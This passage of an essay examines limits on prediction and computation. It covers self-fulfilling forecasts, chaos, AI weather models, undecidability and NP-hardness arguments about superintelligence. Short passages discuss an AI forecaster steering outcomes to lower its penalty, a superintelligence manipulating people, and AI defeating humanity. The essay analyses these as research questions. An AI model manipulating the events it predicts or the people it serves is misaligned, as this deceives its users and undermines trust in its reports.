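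Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other.

1. Ann's computer has a setup that correctly answers "Will Ben's computer say yes?". With this setup, its answer always matches the answer of Ben's computer.
2. Ben's computer has a setup that correctly answers "Will Ann's computer say no?". With this setup, its answer is always the opposite of the answer of Ann's computer.
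3. Ann and Ben can use these setups at the same time, because all their setups are compatible. The two answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

Ann's computer could still infer Ben's, as long as Ben's cannot infer hers. A stronger theorem covers devices that can emulate others, meaning that they can put another device into any of its setups and correctly infer its conclusion. No two devices can emulate each other, whether or not their setups are compatible, so a universe can contain at most one device that emulates all the others. Wolpert jokingly suggested the name "monotheism theorem" for this group of results. (Scriven had already concluded that, under certain conditions, there could be only one omniscient god.)

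The devices can do better if they may make mistakes. Suppose each device has two setups, and Ann and Ben choose between them by separate coin tosses. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing, and he proves that the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both can reach 1/2 if each device answers one of its two questions about the other device perfectly and guesses on the second. Each is then right 75% of the time on average.

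Wolpert's theorems apply to any AI that makes predictions, and Brcic and Yampolskiy include them in their survey of impossibility results for AI. But the theorems concern guarantees that hold in every possible history, and the questions a device fails on are about its own conclusions or those of a device that infers it. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert describes the proofs as extensions of the liar paradox. He also proved that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it, so his theorems do not make any event unpredictable for every device.

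### Public forecasts that come true

An economist who publishes a price forecast may change the price. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, showed that the forecast can still be correct. They were answering the argument that if the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for people's reaction, people will react to the adjusted forecast and falsify it, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani later described this as an infinite regress in *Reflexive Prediction*.

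Suppose that when a pollster announces that a share p of voters will support a candidate, the share that actually does so is 0.8 − 0.5p, because some supporters stay at home when the candidate looks safe. The announcement comes true if

p = 0.8 − 0.5p,

which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. A pollster who adjusts step by step gets there too. Announcing 0.8 would produce 0.4, announcing 0.4 would produce 0.6, and the next results would be 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525. If the reaction were 1 − p instead, a pollster who started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, but an announcement of 0.5 would still come true.

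Such a forecast always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the result only slightly. A forecast of 0 cannot be above the result, and a forecast of 1 cannot be below it. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the gap between result and forecast must therefore pass through zero somewhere. For several quantities at once, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to more dimensions. (A real vote share can take only finitely many values, so the forecast may be slightly off because of rounding.)

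Scriven objected that people's reactions can jump when a forecast changes slightly. For example, a candidate might get 55% of the vote after any forecast of 50% or less, and 45% after any higher forecast, because some voters desert whoever looks likely to win. No forecast would then be correct. He thought jumps at 50% were quite plausible, since that is where the predicted winner changes.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that some otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public forecast unless it is based on a very narrow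 class of data. But publication sometimes makes forecasting easier. Palacio-Vera shows that if nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even when a correct private forecast is impossible.

An AI system that is rewarded for accurate forecasts may not choose the self-fulfilling one, as *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* explains. Suppose that an event has probability 0.8 − 0.5p after a system announces the probability p. The self-fulfilling forecast is then about 0.533. The system's penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the expected penalty is lowest at p = 0.525, where the event's true probability is 0.5375. Announcing 0.525 makes the event slightly easier to predict than announcing 0.533 would, and this lowers the expected penalty by more than the forecast's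 error raises it. A system that picks the best forecast for a given probability, and ignores its own influence on that probability, can settle only at the self-fulfilling forecast.

### Forecasting a contrarian with probabilities

A contrarian who hears a yes-or-no forecast does the opposite, so either forecast turns out wrong, and the forecaster has no intermediate forecast to announce. This is an extreme case of a reaction that jumps rather than changing gradually as the forecast changes.

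A predictor can sometimes forecast a contrarian correctly by giving probabilities. Scriven thought she could defeat these forecasts too, by doing something (100 − r)% of the time whenever the predictor says she will do it r% of the time, but a forecast of 50% would then come true. The 50% forecast works only if her behavior is random. If she orders tea every time she hears "50%", that forecast is wrong too, and there may be no correct forecast at all.

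### Programs that predict one another

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same repair for programs that reason about one another. It begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. No other method would let both predict correctly either. If the first were going to play heads, the second would predict this and play tails, but the first would predict that and play tails too.

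A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs could not in general predict programs that consult the device itself. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore define a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can ask questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?". M may itself consult the oracle, as long as it is certain to finish and output 0 or 1. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

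A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than a half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly a half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle handles all such questions consistently.

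A program can choose whichever of two actions has the higher expected payoff by asking this oracle one question, even if its opponents choose the same way. Programs that do so always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half. Both can know these probabilities, but this does not help either win, because neither can foresee the other's actual choice.

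Any method for finding Nash equilibria can calculate a suitable oracle for a finite set of questions, provided that the programs consult the oracle only about those questions and only a limited number of times. The general oracle is an ideal, like Solomonoff's predictor. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies, which a program can approximate with guesses that eventually settle. Some of these strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium even when the players initially know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies.

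### Systems that cannot react

Most things people want to forecast do not respond to forecasts. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse does not affect the moon. A computer that receives no input while it runs cannot react to a forecast either, so a faster computer with enough memory can run the same program and get the result first. Popper's argument does not rule this out, because the faster computer is simulating another machine rather than itself.

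A system that cannot react to a forecast may still be affected by people who can. In Scriven's example, a comet's predicted return might lead someone to intercept and destroy it. A forecaster can deal with this by keeping the forecast secret or including people's reactions in the calculation.

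## How far can computation forecast the physical world?

A storm does not react to its forecast, but the forecast can still fail for three reasons. Measurements of the storm's current state may be too rough, the calculation may take too long, or the question may be of a kind that no program can answer correctly in every case. Better instruments help with the first problem and faster computers with the second, but neither helps with the third.

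### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A system is chaotic if tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. A simple example is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. The rule involves no chance and is easy to calculate. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011…, then 0.11…. Someone who knows only the first 20 binary digits of the starting number can tell whether each of the first 20 numbers in the sequence, counting the starting number, is above or below a half, but knows nothing about the 21st.

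Suppose more generally that an error starts at size ε and grows at a rate λ, so that after time t it is εe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant. The rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is ln 2 in the doubling example, or about 0.69 per step.

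The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so extending it takes large gains in precision. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. If errors double every day, that is about ten extra days, whether the original horizon was a week or a year.

Ganguly also argues that no agent can compute its own forecast horizon for every chaotic environment, because doing so would involve questions like the halting problem. The proof is only a sketch, and the claim rules out a general method, not estimates for particular systems. A forecaster can estimate the horizon of a given system by running a model from two nearly identical starting states and measuring how fast the results diverge.

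### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, used a calculation of this type to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. He considered a ball moving without friction among three disks, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others.

Suppose two possible paths of the ball are a small distance d apart. They hit the curved disk at points where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. After travelling L = 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R = 5 times as far apart as before.

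An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. If one path hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents even that, because a more exact position makes the velocity less certain.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) extends the argument to a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power but still has to obey the laws of physics. AI Impacts, the research group that published both pieces, contrasts pinball with tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, and with chess, in which machines have far surpassed people. The group sees little room for anyone to improve at pinball.

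Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the path is not, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people.

### Steering without forecasting

Heninger concluded that without predictions nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several readers accepted the calculation but rejected this conclusion. The writer Gwern pointed out that professionals can play pinball for days without losing a ball. Heninger had himself explained that they do this by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the disks.

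A fast controller can also manage the chaotic part. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm after each bounce and a magnet corrects its path. The error grows to roughly 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the next correction reduces it again. This can keep the ball among the disks indefinitely, although the controller never forecasts more than one bounce ahead. One reader gave the example of fusion reactors, where simple but very fast control systems hold in place hot plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

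In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader called chaotic systems "steerable", because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later. Others replied that the controller has to keep pushing, since a chaotic system soon stops doing what the controller wants once contact is lost, and that a rival with faster feedback can cancel the pushes. Heninger's calculation therefore limits what anyone can achieve with one push followed by a long wait, but sets no general limit on an agent that can keep watching and correcting. Similarly, people already manipulate each other without detailed forecasts of each other's behavior, but chaos could prevent a single conversation from determining what someone does months later.

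### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a stricter limit than the formula above. In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones. An error in one cloud can double within an hour and then spread to larger weather systems. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less forecast time than the one before. If, to use invented numbers, halving the size of the smallest error added two days the first time, then one day, then half a day, and so on, the total gain would never exceed four days, however good the instruments became.

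The limit of useful weather forecasts is usually estimated at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Later estimates are only slightly longer. A 2019 study found that reducing initial errors to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts at middle latitudes to about 15 days. In comparisons of more detailed model runs with nearly identical starting conditions, errors stopped growing after about 17 days at middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

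Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They ran the model from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, compared each forecast with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times. Fitting the starting conditions to the following 14 days cut the error at day ten by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the conditions to 32 days instead. They measured the accuracy of these forecasts using the height of a pressure level in the middle atmosphere. The correlation between forecast and actual departures from the normal height stayed above 0.6, the usual standard for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days.

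These are hindcasts, since the method requires data on the same weather it reproduces. The doubling example shows why such success may prove little. If we toss a coin 30 times, write heads as 1 and tails as 0, and use the results as the first 30 digits of the starting number, the doubling rule will reproduce every toss. This doesn't show that coin tosses can be predicted, because we chose the starting number after seeing the results.

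GraphCast had less freedom than this, because the adjustable starting values numbered only about 1.6% of the values to match. But weather at neighbouring places and times is strongly correlated, so the values to match contain much less independent information than their number suggests. Fits beyond two weeks also needed adjustments too fine for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits and are already far more precise than any weather station's measurements.

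The adjustments also partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design, its day-four error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They accept that nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast. But they think the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least 30 days, and that small errors may affect those patterns less than Lorenz supposed.

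### Weather models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast may be unsuitable for measuring Lorenz's limit, because it lacks the rapid early growth of small errors that produces the limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI weather models miss this "butterfly effect" because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average influence of those motions on large weather systems, but not the errors that come from them.

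Part of the evidence comes from neural networks trained to run the weather backwards. One network gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future, even though running the weather backwards should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere, and reversing these processes makes small errors grow rapidly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then used a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables reproduced something like the butterfly effect. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not, but its forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps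 showed faster growth of small errors but was useful for only 2 days. Some of that loss may instead come from taking 24 times as many steps, which gives the one-hour version more chances to accumulate errors of its own.

Newer models that generate many possible forecasts do not clearly solve the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, made five-day forecasts with four such models, all starting from one date in June 2021. In all four, errors spread to larger scales, as they should. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with errors that were already as large as they could get. The fourth, NeuralGCM, had room for rapid error growth there but showed none. A single starting date is weak evidence, but the findings agree with the other results.

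None of these studies produced a forecast beyond two weeks without knowledge of the outcome, so Lorenz's limit may well be roughly right. But an earlier estimate of how much data forecasting requires was far too pessimistic. Current AI models rival the best physics-based ones after training on about 40 years of records, whereas the earlier calculation, cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, put the requirement for forecasting from past data alone at about 10³⁰ years. It assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today. A neural network instead learns how weather patterns change and can apply what it learned in one region to another.

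### Computational irreducibility

Even with perfect measurements, a forecast is useless if it arrives after the event. Halving a weather model's grid spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the calculation takes about 16 times as much work. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s, and at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that the work of simulating many systems can't be avoided. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result much faster than by going through its steps.

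Wolfram's standard example, Rule 30, updates a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour at the next step. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. If the first row has a single black cell and each new row is drawn below the last, the middle column soon looks random. Wolfram knew of no way to find the column's millionth colour without working through about a million rows.

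Rule 90 looks just as simple, but it has a shortcut. A cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black, and the binary digits of a cell's row and position determine its colour directly. The complexity of a rule's pattern is therefore weak evidence of irreducibility, because someone may find a shortcut later. In 2019 Wolfram was still offering a prize for a proof that Rule 30's middle column has no shortcut.

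Some computations are irreducible. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a diagonal argument to show that more time lets programs solve more problems. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps for an input of length n, but not in about n². Another simple rule, Rule 110, can imitate any computer program reasonably efficiently, so no shortcut as fast as Rule 90's works for every starting row. Neither result rules out a method a thousand times faster than direct simulation, or shows that any particular storm is irreducible.

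Irreducibility also concerns exact details, which forecasters can often do without. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible rules for rows of cells become easy to predict if we group the cells into blocks and ignore some detail. AI weather models seem to work in a similar way. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models, according to Chen and colleagues, so step-by-step simulation was not the fastest way to forecast large weather systems.

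### Moore's undecidable machine

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described mechanical systems whose long-run behavior is undecidable even when the starting state is known exactly and computing time is unlimited. One example is a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitably shaped forces. Its motion imitates a Turing machine, and its position encodes the machine's endless tape.

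1. Each time the particle crosses a certain flat surface, two numbers, x and y, give the place where it crosses. The binary digits of y are the symbols on the tape from the machine's current position rightwards. The digits of x are the symbols to the left, starting with the nearest.
2. To move one place to the right along the tape, the machine takes the first digit of y and puts it at the front of x. If x is 0.01 and y is 0.101, they become 0.101 and 0.01. Geometrically, this stretches the square of possible positions in one direction and squeezes it in the other.
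3. What the machine writes and where it moves depend only on the symbol it is reading and its internal state, which a few more digits can record. The first few digits of x and y show which block of the square the particle is in, so a different stretch, squeeze and shift for each block reproduces the machine's rules.
4. Moore showed that suitable forces can carry the particle from one crossing to the next in exactly this way. The machine halts if and only if the particle reaches a particular region.

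No program can determine, for every starting position, whether the particle ever reaches that region, because such a program would solve the halting problem. In ordinary chaos, better knowledge of the starting state always extends the forecast. Here, even perfect knowledge gives no general method for predicting the particle's long-run behavior, though the answer may be easy to find for many individual starting positions.

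A real version would soon fail as a computer. If the surface is a metre wide and we can fix positions to the width of an atom, each coordinate holds only about 33 bits. The machine then has about 66 bits of memory instead of an endless tape, and random disturbances would corrupt them. The undecidability depends on infinite precision, which no physical particle is known to have.

### The spectral gap

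Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that a central question about materials, whether they have a spectral gap, is undecidable. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a quantum system from its lowest energy state to the next one. A material has a gap if this energy stays above a fixed amount however large the sample is, and has none if the energy shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The difference affects how the material behaves at low temperatures.

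Cubitt and colleagues considered particles on an endless square grid, each interacting only with its nearest neighbours. They showed how to design the interactions for any computer program so that the lowest energy state encodes the program's run. The energy of that state depends on whether the program halts, and it determines whether there is a gap. A general method for finding gaps would therefore solve the halting problem.

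The proof uses specially designed particles with an enormous number of possible states, and physicists have proved that some simpler models do have a gap. The theorem is also about an infinite grid. A computer can in principle calculate the energies of any finite sample, though this may take far too long. But measurements on finite samples may be a poor guide to larger ones. In some of these models, the gap appears or disappears suddenly at a certain size, and no program can calculate that size in every case.

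### Does undecidability show that the universe is not a simulation?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that Gödel's theorem limits how much of the physical world computation can capture. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply. If the system is consistent, it leaves some truths unproved, and they suggest that these include physical facts such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They add a "truth predicate" that certifies the missing truths, and they hold that this predicate is part of nature but that no program can compute it. In their view, a simulation would leave those truths out because it runs on a program.

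Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse proving facts about a system with running it. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, can imitate any computer, so no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Yet a laptop can easily run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require answering that question. The essay *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* makes the same objection, that a system's rules can still be carried out even when some questions about it are undecidable.

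This objection is correct. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question. The spectral gap doesn't provide one, because a piece of metal in a laboratory is finite, and how it cools doesn't depend on what an infinite piece would do. They also don't derive any fact about black holes from Gödel's theorem, which only guarantees that some unprovable statement of arithmetic exists. They assume that part of nature is uncomputable, and support this assumption with Lucas and Penrose's claim that human understanding goes beyond computation.

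Redden goes slightly too far in citing the Church–Turing thesis as a reason why no physical process can do what a Turing machine cannot. The thesis is only about what can be computed by following rules. Whether nature contains uncomputable processes is therefore a question for experiment, and no experiment has found one.

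## Does NP-hardness put useful tasks out of reach?

Planning a delivery route, laying out a computer chip and working out the most probable cause of a set of symptoms are all NP-hard in their general form. Useful tasks are rarely the worst cases of such problems and seldom need an exact answer, so NP-hardness doesn't show that greater intelligence soon stops helping. Some people conclude that it does, because they think even the cleverest machine could solve only slightly larger versions of the problems that people already solve. Cryptography does need problems that are hard on typical cases, but NP-hardness does not guarantee that.

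### The argument from hardness

Suppose solving a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can handle 46 variables in a day. A computer a thousand times faster can handle 56, and one a million times faster can handle 66. Each thousandfold increase in speed adds only about ten variables, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Keith Adams relies on hardness of this kind in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 opinion essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed. He objects that "intelligence" is not defined precisely enough to prove anything about a superintelligence, whereas the limits from complexity theory apply to every program, however clever. Hard problems constrain people everywhere, so he expects them to constrain an AI too. He adds that people could build barriers around AI systems out of hard problems, as cryptographers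 do to protect messages. He thinks worries about superintelligence are too hard to falsify to justify extreme measures such as banning whole branches of research.

The writer Ramez Naam applied a similar idea to AI systems that design their own successors. In one model he discusses, a designer of intelligence 1 can create an AI of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. The AI of intelligence 2 has twice the design ability, so it can create one of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.8. The next three would reach about 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, and no successor would exceed 4.

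In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern reconstructs the whole argument, which in shortened form goes as follows.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
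5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference, and so will all such AIs together.

### Gwern's replies

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks that the first five are all doubtful or false. The objection to step 1 is that a task can be NP-hard in general without being hard in the cases that come up. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard, yet people have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a haulage company. They could work out this limit without knowing the best tour, because an easier version of the problem, which drops some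 of the rules for a valid tour, gives a length that no valid tour can be shorter than.

People can often change the task as well. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

Against step 3, Gwern points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors by design. Careful programming and specialised chips can make the same method run orders of magnitude faster, and an AI may also be able to obtain more computers. How much this helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. If a task takes n³ steps, a machine a million times faster can handle problems 100 times larger in the same time, but if it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same machine can increase n by only about 20. Constant factors are so a weak reply for tasks that really do take exponential time.

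Small advantages can still be worth a lot. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize. Gwern's objection to step 5 is that small advantages can also accumulate. By the standard rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. It would then have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match with no draws. Advantages accumulate this way only if contests are repeated and the rival doesn't catch up, so this is most plausible in competitive fields such as trading or war.

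Step 6 does not account for how easily software can be copied. An AI that was no better than a skilled person at any single task could still transform an economy if companies ran a billion copies of it.

Gwern's main complaint about Naam's model is that it gives each AI a fixed amount of computation. An AI that could obtain more would not have to stop at four times its makers' capability, and even one that did would matter a great deal. For comparison, Gwern notes that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although the returns on extra neurons seem to diminish, the consequences for the planet were enormous.

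Computational hardness limits people too. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Scott Aaronson says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as they would need only better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people have. Adams's essay does not answer this, because a limit on every agent does not show how much two agents within that limit can differ in ability. Gwern's replies do not establish that the difference will be large, either. Gwern writes that anyone using hardness to put a limit on AI would have to work out in detail how computing power affects performance on a range of real tasks, and how that performance affects the economy or a war.

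### SAT solvers

Although 3-SAT is NP-hard, engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs, find security flaws and make plans. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a satellite-scheduling problem with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds. Trying every combination is infeasible with even 100 variables.

Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what the clauses then force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. For example, suppose a formula with 100 variables contains these two clauses:

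(¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) and (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z).

If the solver guesses that x and y are both true, the first clause forces z to be true and the second forces it to be false. The solver therefore adds the clause (¬x ∨ ¬y). This one clause rules out a quarter of all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, because the values of the other 97 variables make no difference.

Formulas from engineering tend to have a structure that makes such lessons useful, though researchers cannot fully explain why solvers do so well on them. Random formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable, close to the point where most formulas stop being satisfiable, can be too hard for solvers even when they have far fewer variables than engineering formulas. So can a formula encoding the claim that 101 pigeons fit into 100 holes with one pigeon in each. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the type of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps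 to refute statements of this form. The difficulty here comes from the solvers' method, since a program that can count refutes such statements at once.

### Protein folding

Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard. In a common idealised model, a protein is a string of beads on a cubic grid, and each bead either repels water or does not. The task is to fold the string to put as many water-repelling beads as possible next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold is NP-hard.

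In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. This is consistent with the theorem, because AlphaFold solves a different problem. The proof of NP-hardness uses strings of beads designed to encode a difficult puzzle. Natural proteins come from evolution, which favours those that fold reliably, usually within seconds. If a protein's best fold were extremely hard to find, the protein would probably not settle into it.

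AlphaFold also has information that the idealised problem leaves out. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. Its predictions are less reliable when it has few relatives to compare. Its answer only has to come close to the shape that the protein takes in a cell, and it does not have to prove that this answer has the lowest possible energy. Anyone who argues that some useful task is NP-hard needs to show that the task, with the information available and the accuracy required, is as hard as the mathematical problem that resembles it.

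### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A thousandfold increase in speed adds about ten variables when a method takes 2ⁿ steps. Before October 2026, the best 3-SAT algorithms with a proven running time took about 1.31ⁿ steps, so the same increase added about 26 variables. Even if P and NP differ, a much better method might exist. If one took 2^√n steps, for example, a computer that could handle 10,000 variables could handle about 2,100 more with the same increase in speed.

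In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that 3-SAT has no such method. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some constant δ > 0. This gave the argument from hardness the support it needed, because it meant that making a computer faster by a given factor would add at most a fixed number of variables to the problems it could be sure to solve in the same time, whatever the method.

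Two AI systems independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced its own model's refutation on October 26. Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula with n variables in about

2^(C n log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, √log n eventually outgrows any multiple of log log n, so the exponent falls below δn for every positive δ, however small.

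Both results have proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, as Fortnow reported on the Computational Complexity blog.

Understanding the result took people longer than checking it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the study of them. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams led the work on ETH and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the group produced a clearer one before the release.

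### How the algorithm works

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the main idea of OpenAI's preprint with a small example, the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z). Five of the eight settings of x, y and z make it true: the four in which y is true, and the one in which y is false and x and z are true.

1. Give each clause a score of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Multiply the two scores for each setting and add up the results for all eight settings. The total is 5, the number of solutions.
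2. In the clause (y ∨ z), replace y with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number that we can vary like a dial. Calculating the total again gives 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1 the mixture is just z, so the two clauses no longer share a variable. We can count their solutions separately, 3 for (x ∨ y) and 1 for z, and multiply to get 3.
4. The total is a straight line in T. At T = 1 its height is 3 and its slope is −2, so at T = 0 its height is 5, which is the answer.

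If a formula's 100 variables split into two groups of 50 that share no clauses, counting its solutions takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split because their clauses connect the variables too thoroughly. So the algorithm constructs related formulas that almost split at certain values of T, calculates the total at those values, and works back along the curve to T = 0.

With many variables, the total is a complicated curve instead of a straight line. The algorithm needs both its slope at each value of T and how the slope changes, which take a lot of computation. The groups also still depend on a few shared facts, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm must go through every combination of these facts. Most of the proof is about limiting the computation for all these steps at once. The slightly better bound above is proved in an appendix by a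 different method, which combines small tables of numbers.

### An algorithm that nobody can use

The constant C determines how many variables a formula needs before the algorithm beats trying every setting, and OpenAI's preprint does not give its value. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound would beat 2ⁿ only above about 10³² variables if C were 2. If C were 3, it would take about 10¹²⁶ variables, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. They also trace the constants through the appendix on formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. For these formulas, the proof guarantees an improvement on 2ⁿ only when the total number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

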